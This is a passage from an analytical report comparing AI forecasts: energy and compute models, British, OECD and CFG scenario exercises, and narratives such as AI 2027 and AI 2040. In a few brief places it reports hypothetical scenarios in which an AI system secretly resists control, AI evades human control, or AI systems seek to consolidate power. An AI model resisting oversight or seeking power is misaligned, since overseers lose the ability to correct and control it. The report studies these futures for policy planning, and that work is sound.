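A March 2026 study starts from the energy system instead. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added an AI computing sector to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which links energy, the economy, land use and climate. In GCAM, AI competes with homes and factories for electricity, and the model finds the prices at which supply meets demand. The study covers only the United States. Its central equation is

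electricity use = computation × energy per computation.

Computation grows with national income and shrinks when its price rises. The income elasticity is the percentage by which AI use grows when income grows by 1%, and the price elasticity is the percentage by which it changes when the price rises by 1%.

| Setting | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Energy per computation, baseline | Fixed |
| Energy per computation, Rapid | Performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035 |
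| Energy per computation, Slow | Performance improves by about 180% per decade |
| Income elasticity | 1.6, 2.5 (baseline) and 3.5 |
| Price elasticity | −0.2, −0.7 (baseline) and −1.2 |

In the baseline, AI data centers use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, around 10% of American electricity. Changing the price elasticity moves demand by no more than 5%, so a tax on electricity would do little to restrain it. Raising the income elasticity to 3.5 increases demand in 2050 by about 150%. If income grew 2% a year from 2023, simple compounding of the extra point of elasticity would add only about 70% by 2050.

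The same arithmetic shows when efficiency wins. The next table assumes income growth of 2% a year and ignores changes in price.

| Income elasticity | Yearly growth in AI use | Efficiency gain that keeps electricity use flat | Doubling time of electricity use if efficiency stops improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3.2% | 3.2% a year | 22 years |
| 2.5 | 5.1% | 5.1% a year | 14 years |
| 3.5 | 7.2% | 7.2% a year | 10 years |

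In the Rapid scenario, performance improves by about 34% a year, far more than any row of the table requires, and electricity use falls to levels that Kim and colleagues call implausibly low. Once the gains stop in 2035, income growth pushes demand up again. In the Slow scenario, demand overtakes efficiency sooner and at more moderate elasticities. This result fits a 1.8-fold improvement per decade, or 6% a year, better than the 2.8-fold improvement that "180%" would usually mean.

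These conclusions apply to a mature industry. Sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which no plausible income elasticity could produce. The GCAM study is therefore a better guide to the decades after the current boom than to how the boom will end. Its units of computation are also hard to compare with those in other studies. The baseline implies that all American AI performs about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030, a fifth of what Epoch AI projects for a single training run that year. The electricity figures are more reliable because Kim and colleagues adjusted the energy per computation to match observed consumption.

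Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, add AI to DICE, a model of the climate and the economy, and run it to 2100. This introduces a slower feedback, in which AI increases warming, and warming damages the economy and makes AI less profitable. Under weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C of warming by 2100 if it helps growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and 0.8°C if it brings a new industrial revolution. In the first case, the feedback has only a small effect on investment, lowering the best share of output to invest in AI in 2100 from 3.7% to 3.3%. The results depend much more on how useful AI turns out to be, which Ye and colleagues had to assume, than on how much energy its data centers use.

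### Whether training compute can keep growing until 2035

A simple calculation can test current growth against the energy supply. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, divides the growth of the largest training runs into two parts:

growth in compute = growth in energy × growth in computation per joule.

He starts with a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, it uses 3 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 83 gigawatt-hours. Training compute has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2012, and nine more years at that rate would multiply it by about 81,000, to 2.4 × 10³¹ FLOP for the 2035 run.

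If hardware efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, it will be about 21 times as high by 2035. Energy use then has to grow about 3,900-fold (81,000 ÷ 21), to roughly 330 TWh. Over a 60-day run, that averages 230 gigawatts, nearly half the average output of all US power stations in 2023. The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Total gain by 2035 | Growth in energy | Average power over 60 days |
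|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11-fold | 7,600-fold | 440 gigawatts |
| 40% | 21-fold | 3,900-fold | 230 gigawatts |
| 67% | 100-fold | 810-fold | 47 gigawatts |

The last row is Sharma's own scenario, which he considers feasible. An 800-fold increase in energy would match the recent trend in power for the largest runs, but a hundredfold gain in efficiency would not match the historical rate, which Kim and colleagues put at about 30% a year. Elsewhere in his paper, Sharma allows only a tenfold gain by 2035 for the same scenario. A hundredfold gain would bring hardware to 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, a third of the limit that Erdil and colleagues estimate for current chip technology at 16-bit precision. The limit would be higher at lower precision.

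Sharma's starting efficiency for 2026 is probably optimistic too. Epoch AI's projection for 2030, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP on 10 gigawatts for 60 days, implies 1.9 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. If efficiency improves by 40% a year until then, the 2026 figure would be half of Sharma's, and using it would double every entry in the last column.

Growth of 3.5-fold a year therefore looks unlikely to last until 2035. Sharma's faster scenario, 4.2-fold a year, would need over 1,100 gigawatts if efficiency kept improving by 40%. But if growth slowed modestly, to threefold a year, the 2035 run would need about 55 gigawatts, or about 15 if the developer were willing to train for seven months. Energy constraints give strong reason to expect slower growth in the early 2030s, but little reason to expect growth to stop.

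### What the models leave out

None of these models can generate a war over Taiwan or an accident that turns the public against AI, though a user can imitate some such events by hand. In GATE, for instance, a user can cap training runs or tax hardware, but the model doesn't make governments more likely to impose these measures as AI becomes more dangerous. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub notes that GATE counts the benefits of AI research to society but omits harms such as loss of control over weapons, biological hazards and political instability. A planner who counted these harms might choose to slow down.

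The models also simplify the physical world. GCAM has no local grid limits in its AI sector, although *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) projects that 10% to 15% of data centers worldwide will face connection delays in 2030. GATE's ceiling on hardware efficiency assumes today's type of chip, so a new method of computing could make that ceiling far too low.

To simulate a capability-driven scenario in GATE, a user would have to change how the model treats software. Research depends on spending, and a tenfold increase in spending speeds up software progress by only 38%. Each tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the pace roughly in half, so keeping it steady would take almost 200 times the spending. Software initially improves about twofold a year and can never become more than 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025. At tenfold a year, Epoch AI's more recent best guess, it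 would reach that ceiling in four years. Potlogea and Ho conclude that software-only acceleration is effectively impossible in GATE. That could change if a user let AI agents do the research and set higher returns and a higher ceiling.

The compute required for full automation matters just as much. A new training method that cut it a thousandfold would bring automation forward by years without any extra chips. GATE also assigns no value to abilities beyond those of human workers, so it leaves out the superintelligence central to many capability-driven scenarios.

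Sharma's calculation omits software efficiency. If a power shortage kept the largest training runs at their 2032 size but software still became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would be 27 times as large by 2035. It would grow less if researchers needed ever larger experiments to find those improvements, and one can't tell from the energy figures whether they would.

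## Scenario exercises by governments and policy institutes

Scenario exercises include wars, elections and changes of policy, which simulations leave out because nobody has good equations for them. In a typical exercise, a government or research institute gathers experts, agrees with them on the most important unknowns, and writes a few stories about the future that differ on those points. The stories are much less precise than a simulation, but they can cover anything the participants think of.

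The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which gives the British government scientific advice, published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. It contains five detailed scenarios for the world in 2030, which government departments use to test their plans.

### From 32 combinations to five

The office wrote its first set in 2023, in a hurry, for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed. The work had four steps:

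1. The team chose five critical uncertainties. They were capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; how widely people use AI; and geopolitics.
2. For each one, it described two plausible extremes for 2030. Five uncertainties with two extremes each give 2⁵, or 32, combinations.
3. It compared every extreme with every other and discarded combinations that were incoherent or implausible. This left 13.
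4. Experts voted for the five that they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a story for each.

Foresight researchers call the third step morphological analysis. Any pair of extremes, such as high capability with low use, appears in eight of the 32 combinations, so ruling out one pair removes a quarter of them. Ruling out three pairs can leave only 12. A shortlist of 13 could therefore depend on very few judgments about what is plausible, and a reader who rejects one of them would have reason to restore several discarded futures.

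GO-Science also deliberately left new British government policies out of the stories, because departments need a fixed background against which to test their own. It included no largely benign story, so that each one would give policymakers problems to solve. The number of bad futures in the set is therefore not evidence of how likely a bad future is.

### The six uncertainties and five scenarios of 2026

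For the 2026 edition, GO-Science kept the uncertainties broadly the same but separated job losses from use, which made six. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each of them:

- **Capability.** At 1, AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones. At 5, it outperforms experts at nearly everything cognitive.
- **Distribution and access.** At 1, a few companies and countries monopolize the best models. At 5, many compete, and open-weight models are about as good as closed ones.
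- **Security.** At 1, AI systems often evade human control and misuse is severe. At 5, they act as intended.
- **Adoption.** At 1, use is regular but uneven, and people give AI little autonomy. At 5, AI runs through the whole economy.
- **Labor displacement.** At 1, AI mostly helps workers. At 5, it mostly replaces them.
- **Global cooperation.** At 1, rivalry leads to conflict and disrupts supply chains. At 5, countries still compete but share standards for governing AI.

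| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI disappoints investors, and businesses adopt it about as gradually as factories adopted electricity. Technical progress is equally slow in Open Frontier, but cheap open-weight models and cyberattacks spread quickly. Augmented Growth is an economic boom in which people keep their jobs and direct teams of AI agents. In Transformation Economy, the same level of AI replaces large numbers of office workers, and most of the profits leave Britain. In Take-Off, AI that automates AI research surpasses human experts from 2029, and the leading system secretly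 resists control.

The scores are labels rather than measurements. Slow Burn, for instance, scores 2 for access in an annex to the report but 3 in the story itself. The five scenarios are also a tiny sample of the 15,625 possible combinations of six uncertainties with five levels each. None of them includes highly capable AI that few people use. In all three scenarios with a capability score of 3 or more, adoption scores at least 4. GO-Science generally assumes that better AI attracts more users, though it accepts that limited access, law or custom could prevent this.

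### How chips and electricity enter the stories

None of the six uncertainties is compute or energy. In 2023 "constraints" shared an axis with ownership and access. In 2026 GO-Science moved them into capability, to which it thought they were more directly related. Compute is now one of eight factors under that heading, and energy is not among the eight. Even so, infrastructure influences all five stories:

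- In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because of a shortage of compute, limits of current AI designs, and too little good data for specialized work.
- In Open Frontier, it slows after 2028 because a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce. Businesses then choose open-weight models partly because they need less of it.
- In Augmented Growth, demand for AI outgrows the electricity grid and the data centers, so organizations have to decide where AI is worth using.
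- In Transformation Economy, only two American companies can afford the largest training runs. Britain has expensive electricity and slow planning decisions, so it rents computing power from the rest of Europe and loses part of the economic gain.
- In Take-Off, shortages of compute limit adoption only slightly.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, but one scores 2 for displacement and the other scores 4. GO-Science attributes the lower displacement to law, social expectations and practical obstacles, and lists scarce compute as one reason companies automate fewer jobs. In these two scenarios, infrastructure affects how many people lose their work but not how capable AI is.

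GO-Science acknowledges in its list of limitations that compute, data, energy and infrastructure could be a significant constraint in many futures. In an annex, it states that the high-adoption scenarios assume continued exponential growth in the world's stock of AI chips, continued gains in training efficiency, and AI that costs much less than a human worker. It recommends further modeling of all these limits.

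### What the choice hides and what it gains

A capability score of 1 does not identify the cause of the slowdown. The cause matters because new supplies can end a chip shortage but cannot remove a limit of current methods. Slow Burn mixes the two causes. Its outlook to 2040 treats the slowdown as a sign that AI needs fundamentally new designs, even though a compute shortage contributed to it. The outlook for Open Frontier has capabilities improving gradually through the 2030s and does not consider a rebound when supply returns.

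The choice also prevents users from varying compute and capability separately. Developers might build excellent models but have too few chips to serve more than a small number of customers. The usage limits that Anthropic introduced in 2026 were a mild version of this. Such a world would have a capability score of 4 or 5 and an adoption score of 1 or 2, and no scenario in the set has that combination. This may be the most important omission for anyone who expects infrastructure to determine the pace of AI development.

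There are still good reasons for the choice. A seventh uncertainty would double the number of combinations of extremes, from 64 to 128. The tightest limit on AI also keeps changing, from chip packaging to memory to gas turbines, so an axis based on one of them could be out of date within a year. Most departments need to know the consequences of AI more than its causes. An official who plans retraining programs needs to know roughly how many people will lose their jobs and how soon, but often doesn't need to know which component was scarce.

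Departments tend to bring infrastructure back in when they apply the scenarios to their own work. A health service that wants to use AI in every hospital, for example, has to work out where the computing will come from. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It then redefined "access" as the infrastructure and skills needed to deploy AI at scale, and the dependencies they create.

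A proposal to build public data centers in Britain shows how a stress test works. In Slow Burn, the data centers would add little, since compute does not limit adoption. In Augmented Growth, they would relieve a serious bottleneck, and in Transformation Economy, they would keep some of the profits in Britain. In Open Frontier, they would be valuable only if the government had bought the chips before the conflict. In Take-Off, Britain could own plenty of chips and still lack the best models, because the United States controls access to them. The policy looks useful in three of the five scenarios, but GO-Science gives no probabilities, so this count does not measure the policy's expected value. The warning that the government would need to buy chips before a conflict is more useful than the count.

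### The OECD's four rates of progress

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, sorts scenarios into four classes by the speed of AI progress and illustrates each with a past technology. It also estimates AI's time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate and scores nine AI abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. Problem solving scored 2 in late 2024.

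| Class | Software time horizon in mid-2030 | Problem solving in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours | 2 | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | 2 days | 3 | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | 24 days | 4 | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Over a month | 5 | Cost of DNA sequencing |

The time horizons come from simple extrapolation. In the second class, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. In the third, the horizon keeps doubling at its 2025 pace, and in the fourth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table appears to use 24-hour days. A horizon of 2.3 hours in late 2025 that doubles every seven months reaches about 585 hours by mid-2030, which is 24 full days, or more than three months of ordinary work.

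Some of these figures are already out of date. GO-Science puts the horizon at 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared. That is three times the stalled figure for 2030. By November it was about 40 hours, or a working week, close to the 48 hours that the second class reaches in 2030. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass the third figure around the start of 2028. Progress could still stall or slow, but from a much higher level.

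The capability levels in the two slow British scenarios also now look too low for software. In both, progress slows after 2028, and in 2030 AI completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. Even at the old pace of doubling every seven months, the time horizon would grow from a working week in November 2026 to nearly three months of work by the end of 2028. The slow scenarios may still describe office work in general, since GO-Science warns that METR's tasks do not represent messier kinds of work.

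The OECD's scheme treats infrastructure as an input. Hobbs and colleagues write that progress could stall if larger models stop bringing gains, developers cannot get more compute and data, investment falls, or public caution or policy holds it back. Each class therefore groups very different causes under one speed of progress, much as the British capability score does. The paper also describes eight variations, which change what AI can do but not the supply of chips or power. They include "Forgetful AI", which learns poorly on the job, and "Digital-Only AI", which remains weak at physical tasks.

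Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four classes. They interviewed nine specialists, whose expectations for 2030 mostly matched the two middle classes. All nine considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, and they had little confidence that they could predict the pace.

### The Centre for Future Generations and the order of causes

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, finished a more elaborate set in April 2025, *The future of AI*, which contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and whether one actor or several control its development.

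| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrow but useful applications |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate with capable agents |
| Diplomacy | Serious incidents lead governments to cooperate on safety |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete through state-backed programs |
| Take-off | AI research automates itself and capability grows explosively |

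CFG started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions. Three concern capability and who leads: whether AI agents become economically useful, whether AI can speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold, and whether one developer is a year ahead of its rivals. The other six are whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, whether developers know how to align very capable systems, whether the American lead over China is under a year, whether powerful open-weight models are available, whether the American and Chinese governments are in an all-out race, and whether at least 20 countries or regions have agreed on binding limits. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers, which CFG filtered and combined into about ten groups.

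The discarded factors include chip shortages, a disruption of Taiwan's chip industry, a shortage of training data and a global recession. CFG classified all four as "upstream", meaning they act mainly by changing the answers to the nine questions. A chip shortage, for example, makes automated AI research less likely. CFG also removed "downstream" factors such as job losses, which mostly follow from the answers.

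This filter makes the nine questions more independent of each other. It also removes infrastructure because infrastructure is a cause, so its absence from the core is not evidence that it matters little. Someone studying what drives AI development would probably keep the upstream factors and ask how strongly each one changes the answers.

Compute does reappear in the stories. Big AI is close to a pure infrastructure-driven scenario because computing power becomes the main determinant of capability. The United States controls the supply of chips, and Chinese developers fall more than a year behind by early 2027. In Plateau, by contrast, companies greatly increase their computing power but capability still reaches a ceiling. Comparing the two scenarios does not isolate the effect of more compute, because they also differ in investment, open-weight models and many other respects.

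After writing the stories, CFG also estimated the largest training run in each scenario. Training compute initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau, threefold in Big AI, 3.25-fold in Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5-fold in Take-off, and growth declines fastest in Plateau. All these rates are below the four- to fivefold growth that Epoch AI measured. An AI incident in 2028 slows compute growth in Diplomacy, an invasion of Taiwan slows it in one ending of Arms Race, and in another story compute growth speeds up because AI systems are trying to consolidate their power. Compute mostly follows events in these estimates, so they cannot show what would happen if chip supply determined the pace of AI development.

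The scenarios are dated, so readers can already check some of them. In Plateau, progress has flattened by late 2026, but METR found that the time horizon of actual AI models was doubling faster than before. Big AI has China lagging far behind, which also looks unlikely, since Parekh estimates the lag at three to six months. The scenario attributes China's lag to export controls, so a shorter lag is some evidence that control of hardware matters less than Big AI assumes.

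### Comparing the exercises

| Exercise | Role of infrastructure | Role of safety and governance | Horizon | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, 2023 | Part of one axis | Safety is an axis; no new British policy | 2030 | None |
| GO-Science, 2026 | Input within the capability axis; shock in Open Frontier | Mostly outcomes; other governments act, Britain's does not | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | None; outside the project's scope |
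| Hobbs and colleagues | Input | Policy is one possible cause of speed; safety is largely absent | 2030 | None; interviewees leaned toward the middle classes |
| CFG | Removed from the core; assumption in Big AI; shock in a Taiwan war | Causes, and several of the nine core questions | 2029 to 2032 | None; considered and rejected |

The exercises differ most in how they treat safety. In the British scenarios, safety mostly results from other developments and never changes the pace of progress. Dangerous incidents lead to better safeguards in Augmented Growth, and rivalry leads governments to neglect them in Take-Off. In CFG's Diplomacy scenario, by contrast, a safety test reveals hidden risks in an American model and prompts a pause, and after a second incident governments and companies develop AI more cautiously. CFG's scenarios are therefore more useful for studying whether governance can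 change the course of AI, while the British set is better for testing a particular British policy.

Two other institutes focus on power between states. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has written scenarios for national security planners that range from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence outside human control. RAND published eight scenarios in 2025 for how AGI could affect the rise and fall of nations, with the degree of centralization in AGI development as a crucial factor. Both sets mainly address who would hold power once AI became very capable, rather than the earlier question of chips and electricity.

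### What groups of experts can establish

Experts often notice what a draft has left out. CFG assumed in its first version of Arms Race that escalating competition would end in open conflict. Reviewers argued that the two sides might instead settle into a long, tense division of the world, so the final version includes both endings. The release of strong Chinese open-weight models during the project prompted CFG to add another ending, in which development is spread across more countries. Experts can also recognize combinations that make no sense, and users can identify which distinctions affect a decision.

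Judgments about plausibility are less reliable, because they depend on what people currently believe. CFG excluded an arms race without automated AI research because it believed governments would make AI a top security priority only if AI research were automated. Others could reasonably disagree, since the United States imposed strict chip controls in 2022, long before AI could do much research. CFG also left out a future in which powerful open-weight models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policy. Such choices are sensible for a planning tool, but they mean readers cannot infer likelihoods from the set of scenarios.

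Scenarios can also be biased toward what people find easy to imagine. In discussions that GO-Science commissioned in 2023, members of the public found the risks of AI easier to picture than its benefits. Experts may similarly find slow, technical obstacles, such as a three-year wait for an electrical transformer, harder to picture than a rogue AI.

The choice of participants also matters. Hobbs and colleagues selected interviewees for their knowledge of computer science or robotics. They can judge whether current methods will keep working, but they have no special insight into how quickly utilities can connect a data center. The British workshops had the advantage of including the energy department. CFG excluded people with direct industry affiliations to keep out commercial interests, but this also excluded the people who know most about chip orders and construction schedules.

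GO-Science writes that compute places "some limits" on automation in its Transformation Economy scenario, but discussion alone cannot settle how large those limits are. Suppose that replacing one worker takes one AI agent, which produces 100 tokens a second with a model of 100 billion active parameters. The agent needs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. An H100 that works as efficiently as in Meta's training of Llama 3.1 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, enough for 20 agents. A million agents would then need 50,000 chips and about 85 megawatts, which fits in a single data center.

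If each job instead took ten agents and a model ten times as large, doing the work of the same million people would require 5 million chips and 8.5 gigawatts, about a quarter of Great Britain's average electricity demand. Both estimates are probably too low, since chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models. Computing power would hardly restrict automation in Britain under the lower estimate, but it could be the main restriction under the higher one. Workshop participants can raise this question, but answering it requires measurements of how AI agents work.

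Agreement between the exercises is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. Hobbs and Docherty commented on CFG's drafts, and Hobbs also advised on the 2026 British scenarios. Three of the experts CFG consulted worked at CIGI, and others worked at RAND and Epoch AI. Britain's AI Security Institute helped produce the 2026 scenarios, and one of its researchers was among the OECD's nine interviewees. All three projects also use data from METR and Epoch AI. A mistake in those data, or an assumption common among this fairly small group of people, could therefore appear in every set of scenarios.

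## Scenarios written as stories, expert surveys and how forecasts have fared

Individual writers and small teams have produced some of the most widely read scenarios for AI. Government workshops consider several possible futures, but these writers usually describe one course of events in detail and argue for it. Each event has to lead to the next, so readers can look for the step the rest depends on and ask what would happen if it failed. Four influential texts from 2024 to 2026 each start from a different cause: computing power, automated research, slow adoption and an international agreement.

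### From computing power to automated research

*Situational Awareness* (June 2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, starts from the growth of training clusters. He expected the largest to grow tenfold every two years, from about 1 gigawatt and a million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 100 gigawatts in 2030, at a cost of more than $1 trillion. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow roughly threefold a year. By around 2027 this would produce AI that could do an AI researcher's job. Huge numbers of copies would then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and the US government would take charge of the most advanced work to stay ahead of China.

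The story depends on growth in effective compute producing AI that can do research. If larger models scored higher on tests but still could not do research on their own, there would be no sudden acceleration, and revenue from customers would have to cover the cost of the clusters. Aschenbrenner expected progress to slow in the 2030s if AGI had not arrived by then, because spending cannot keep growing at that pace for long.

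His infrastructure forecast for 2026 was accurate. Epoch AI's figures imply that Colossus 2, the largest data center in November 2026, had the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. His later figures look too high. He forecast 10 gigawatts for 2028 and 100 gigawatts for 2030, but if the record for power capacity at one site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach about 5 gigawatts at the end of 2028 and 28 gigawatts at the end of 2030.

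*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) centers on an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents gradually take over its research. According to *AI 2027 what superintelligence looks like*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the agents automate most of the work by mid-2027 and speed up progress tenfold. China steals one of the models, the rivalry escalates, and OpenBrain creates a superhuman AI researcher. The story then splits into two endings, a race and a slowdown.

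Chips matter in this story, but the sudden acceleration comes from the tenfold speed-up in research. Romeo Dean's compute forecast, one of the story's supplements, starts from bottlenecks in the chip supply chain and projects that the world's AI computing power will grow about 2.25-fold a year through 2027. Epoch AI has since measured faster growth, about 3.3-fold a year.

That speed-up is possible only if AI labor can largely replace experiments. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, making software progress ten times as fast takes about 66 times as much research labor if experiment compute stays on its old trend. If experiments proved harder to replace, research would still accelerate, but over years instead of months. Rivals would then have time to catch up and governments would have time to react, but much of the political plot depends on their not having that time.

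### The curve behind the AI 2027 dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a model of when AI would become a superhuman coder, able to do the programming in AI research far faster and more cheaply than people. The model extends METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. In one version, which the forecasters considered about as likely as steady exponential growth, the horizon is 15 minutes in early 2025, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

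months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1.

As n grows, the result approaches 45 months but never passes it. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028.

| Doublings | Months since the start | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 29 | 6 working weeks |
| 20 | 40 | 131 working years |
| 30 | 43 | 134,000 working years |

A computational physicist who went through the code in 2025 objected that with such a curve the starting point hardly matters, so data on what today's AI can do barely affect the predicted date. If a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, the curve gets there in 37 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes, and in 45 months from one of 15 billionths of a second.

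The physicist also pointed out that the forecasters had treated the 10% figure as certain, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model. The physicist found their reasons for the figure weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them, but correcting for that would make recent progress look slower, not faster.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, checked the critique for errors before publication and agreed to remove the argument about release dates, but still disagreed about the method. His next version, in June 2025, allowed for uncertainty in the 10% figure. Another defense was that few of the people involved had based their beliefs on the model, which served mainly as a check on their broader judgment. That may well be true, but it means the model adds little support to the forecast dates.

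At the end of 2025 the group replaced the model with the AI Futures Model. According to Sarma and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of AI 2027, had by then moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. In 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that his median date for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues had meanwhile added a note to AI 2027 explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median dates had always been later.

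So far, the disputed curve has predicted the time horizon well. It implies that the 80% horizon would reach 3 hours about 14 months after the start, in spring 2026, and AI reached that level in April. But steady doubling every 4.5 months would have reached 3 hours only two months later than the curve. The gap widens later, with the disputed curve reaching ten working years after 37 months and steady doubling after 73, so the curve's early accuracy does not resolve the physicist's objection.

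### Adoption as the slow step

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as AI 2027. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which changes the economy only after people have turned inventions into products, learned to trust them and reorganized their work. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that American manufacturers adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a sudden gain in capability would matter much less, because hospitals, courts and factories would take years to use it.

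The argument depends on people and organizations continuing to set the pace of adoption, even when AI is very capable. If AI systems could adapt to each workplace and solve their own deployment problems, as Aschenbrenner expects, the comparison with electricity would be much weaker.

The evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns much weaker models. In one experiment, management consultants who used GPT-4 did better on tasks within its abilities and worse on tasks outside them. In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with experienced software developers, who took 19% longer when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Danish data showed almost no effect on the labor market through early 2024. None of this rules out a later transformation, since electricity also had little measurable effect at first.

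AI companies may be an exception to slow adoption. They can use their own agents for research without waiting for regulators or customers, so capability could advance quickly inside them while the rest of the economy barely changed. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is consistent with this. Slow adoption elsewhere would then hold back AI development mainly by reducing AI companies' revenue, which would leave them less to spend on chips.

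### An agreement that depends on chips

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by the AI 2027 team, has a different purpose from the earlier story. It recommends a set of policies, named Plan A, that the team does not expect governments to adopt. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but an agreement between the United States and China delays it until 2040. Thomas Larsen described development that takes "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

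According to the text of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the two countries reach the agreement in 2029, and AI developers have to make all their research public. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains how it would work:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and manufacture.
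2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the size and power use of data centers. The plan's writers estimate that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to data centers that inspectors from both countries can monitor.
4. They raise a shared ceiling on capability, then hold it in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted people. AI systems of that level spend several years working out how to make superintelligence safe.

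Plan A depends on joint control of chips. Governance sets the pace of AI development, but governments can enforce their decisions only while dangerous AI requires large numbers of chips that inspectors can count. The plan therefore works only if infrastructure remains a limit.

If the agreement collapsed, the race would resume. Alexander calls this the biggest risk of going too slowly and points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. One side could also use the missing 1.5% of its chips to build superintelligence in secret, though the plan's writers calculate that this would take more than a decade.

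That calculation depends heavily on how fast software improves. If software became ten times as efficient each year, the hidden 1.5% could do as much after 22 months as all of that country's chips could at the start. If it became three times as efficient each year, this would take just under four years. A secret project would still need other advances, but a delay of more than a decade seems to require that the agreement slow software progress as well. Public research makes that harder, because the secret project could use every published method.

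The plan's writers give a covert Chinese project less than a 10% chance of success and conclude that China would not find it worthwhile. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog replied that China would still gain from the agreement if it slowed the United States. Another reader doubted that AI would keep needing expensive hardware, because new kinds of analog computing might be millions of times as efficient.

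The political objections are more serious. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would be attracted by access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. A deal that preserved a clear American lead would look to Beijing like containment. If Chinese models are only three to six months behind, as Parekh estimates, the United States would give up a smaller capability lead than this suggests, but it would still give up much of the advantage of owning about 72% of the world's AI compute.

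Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan lacks decision procedures. The plan describes in detail how governments would see each other's compute, but not how the two countries would settle a dispute over whether to raise the ceiling. Without a way to do so, the first serious disagreement could end the deal.

### What AI researchers expected

Surveys collect far more opinions than any story but little of the reasoning behind them. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for a 50% chance of full automation of labor was 2116. A year earlier, the median dates were 2060 and 2164.

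The survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that outperformed people at every task should also be able to do every occupation, and fully consistent respondents would have given similar dates rather than dates 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless interpret the gap partly as a delay between capability and widespread use, writing that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability.

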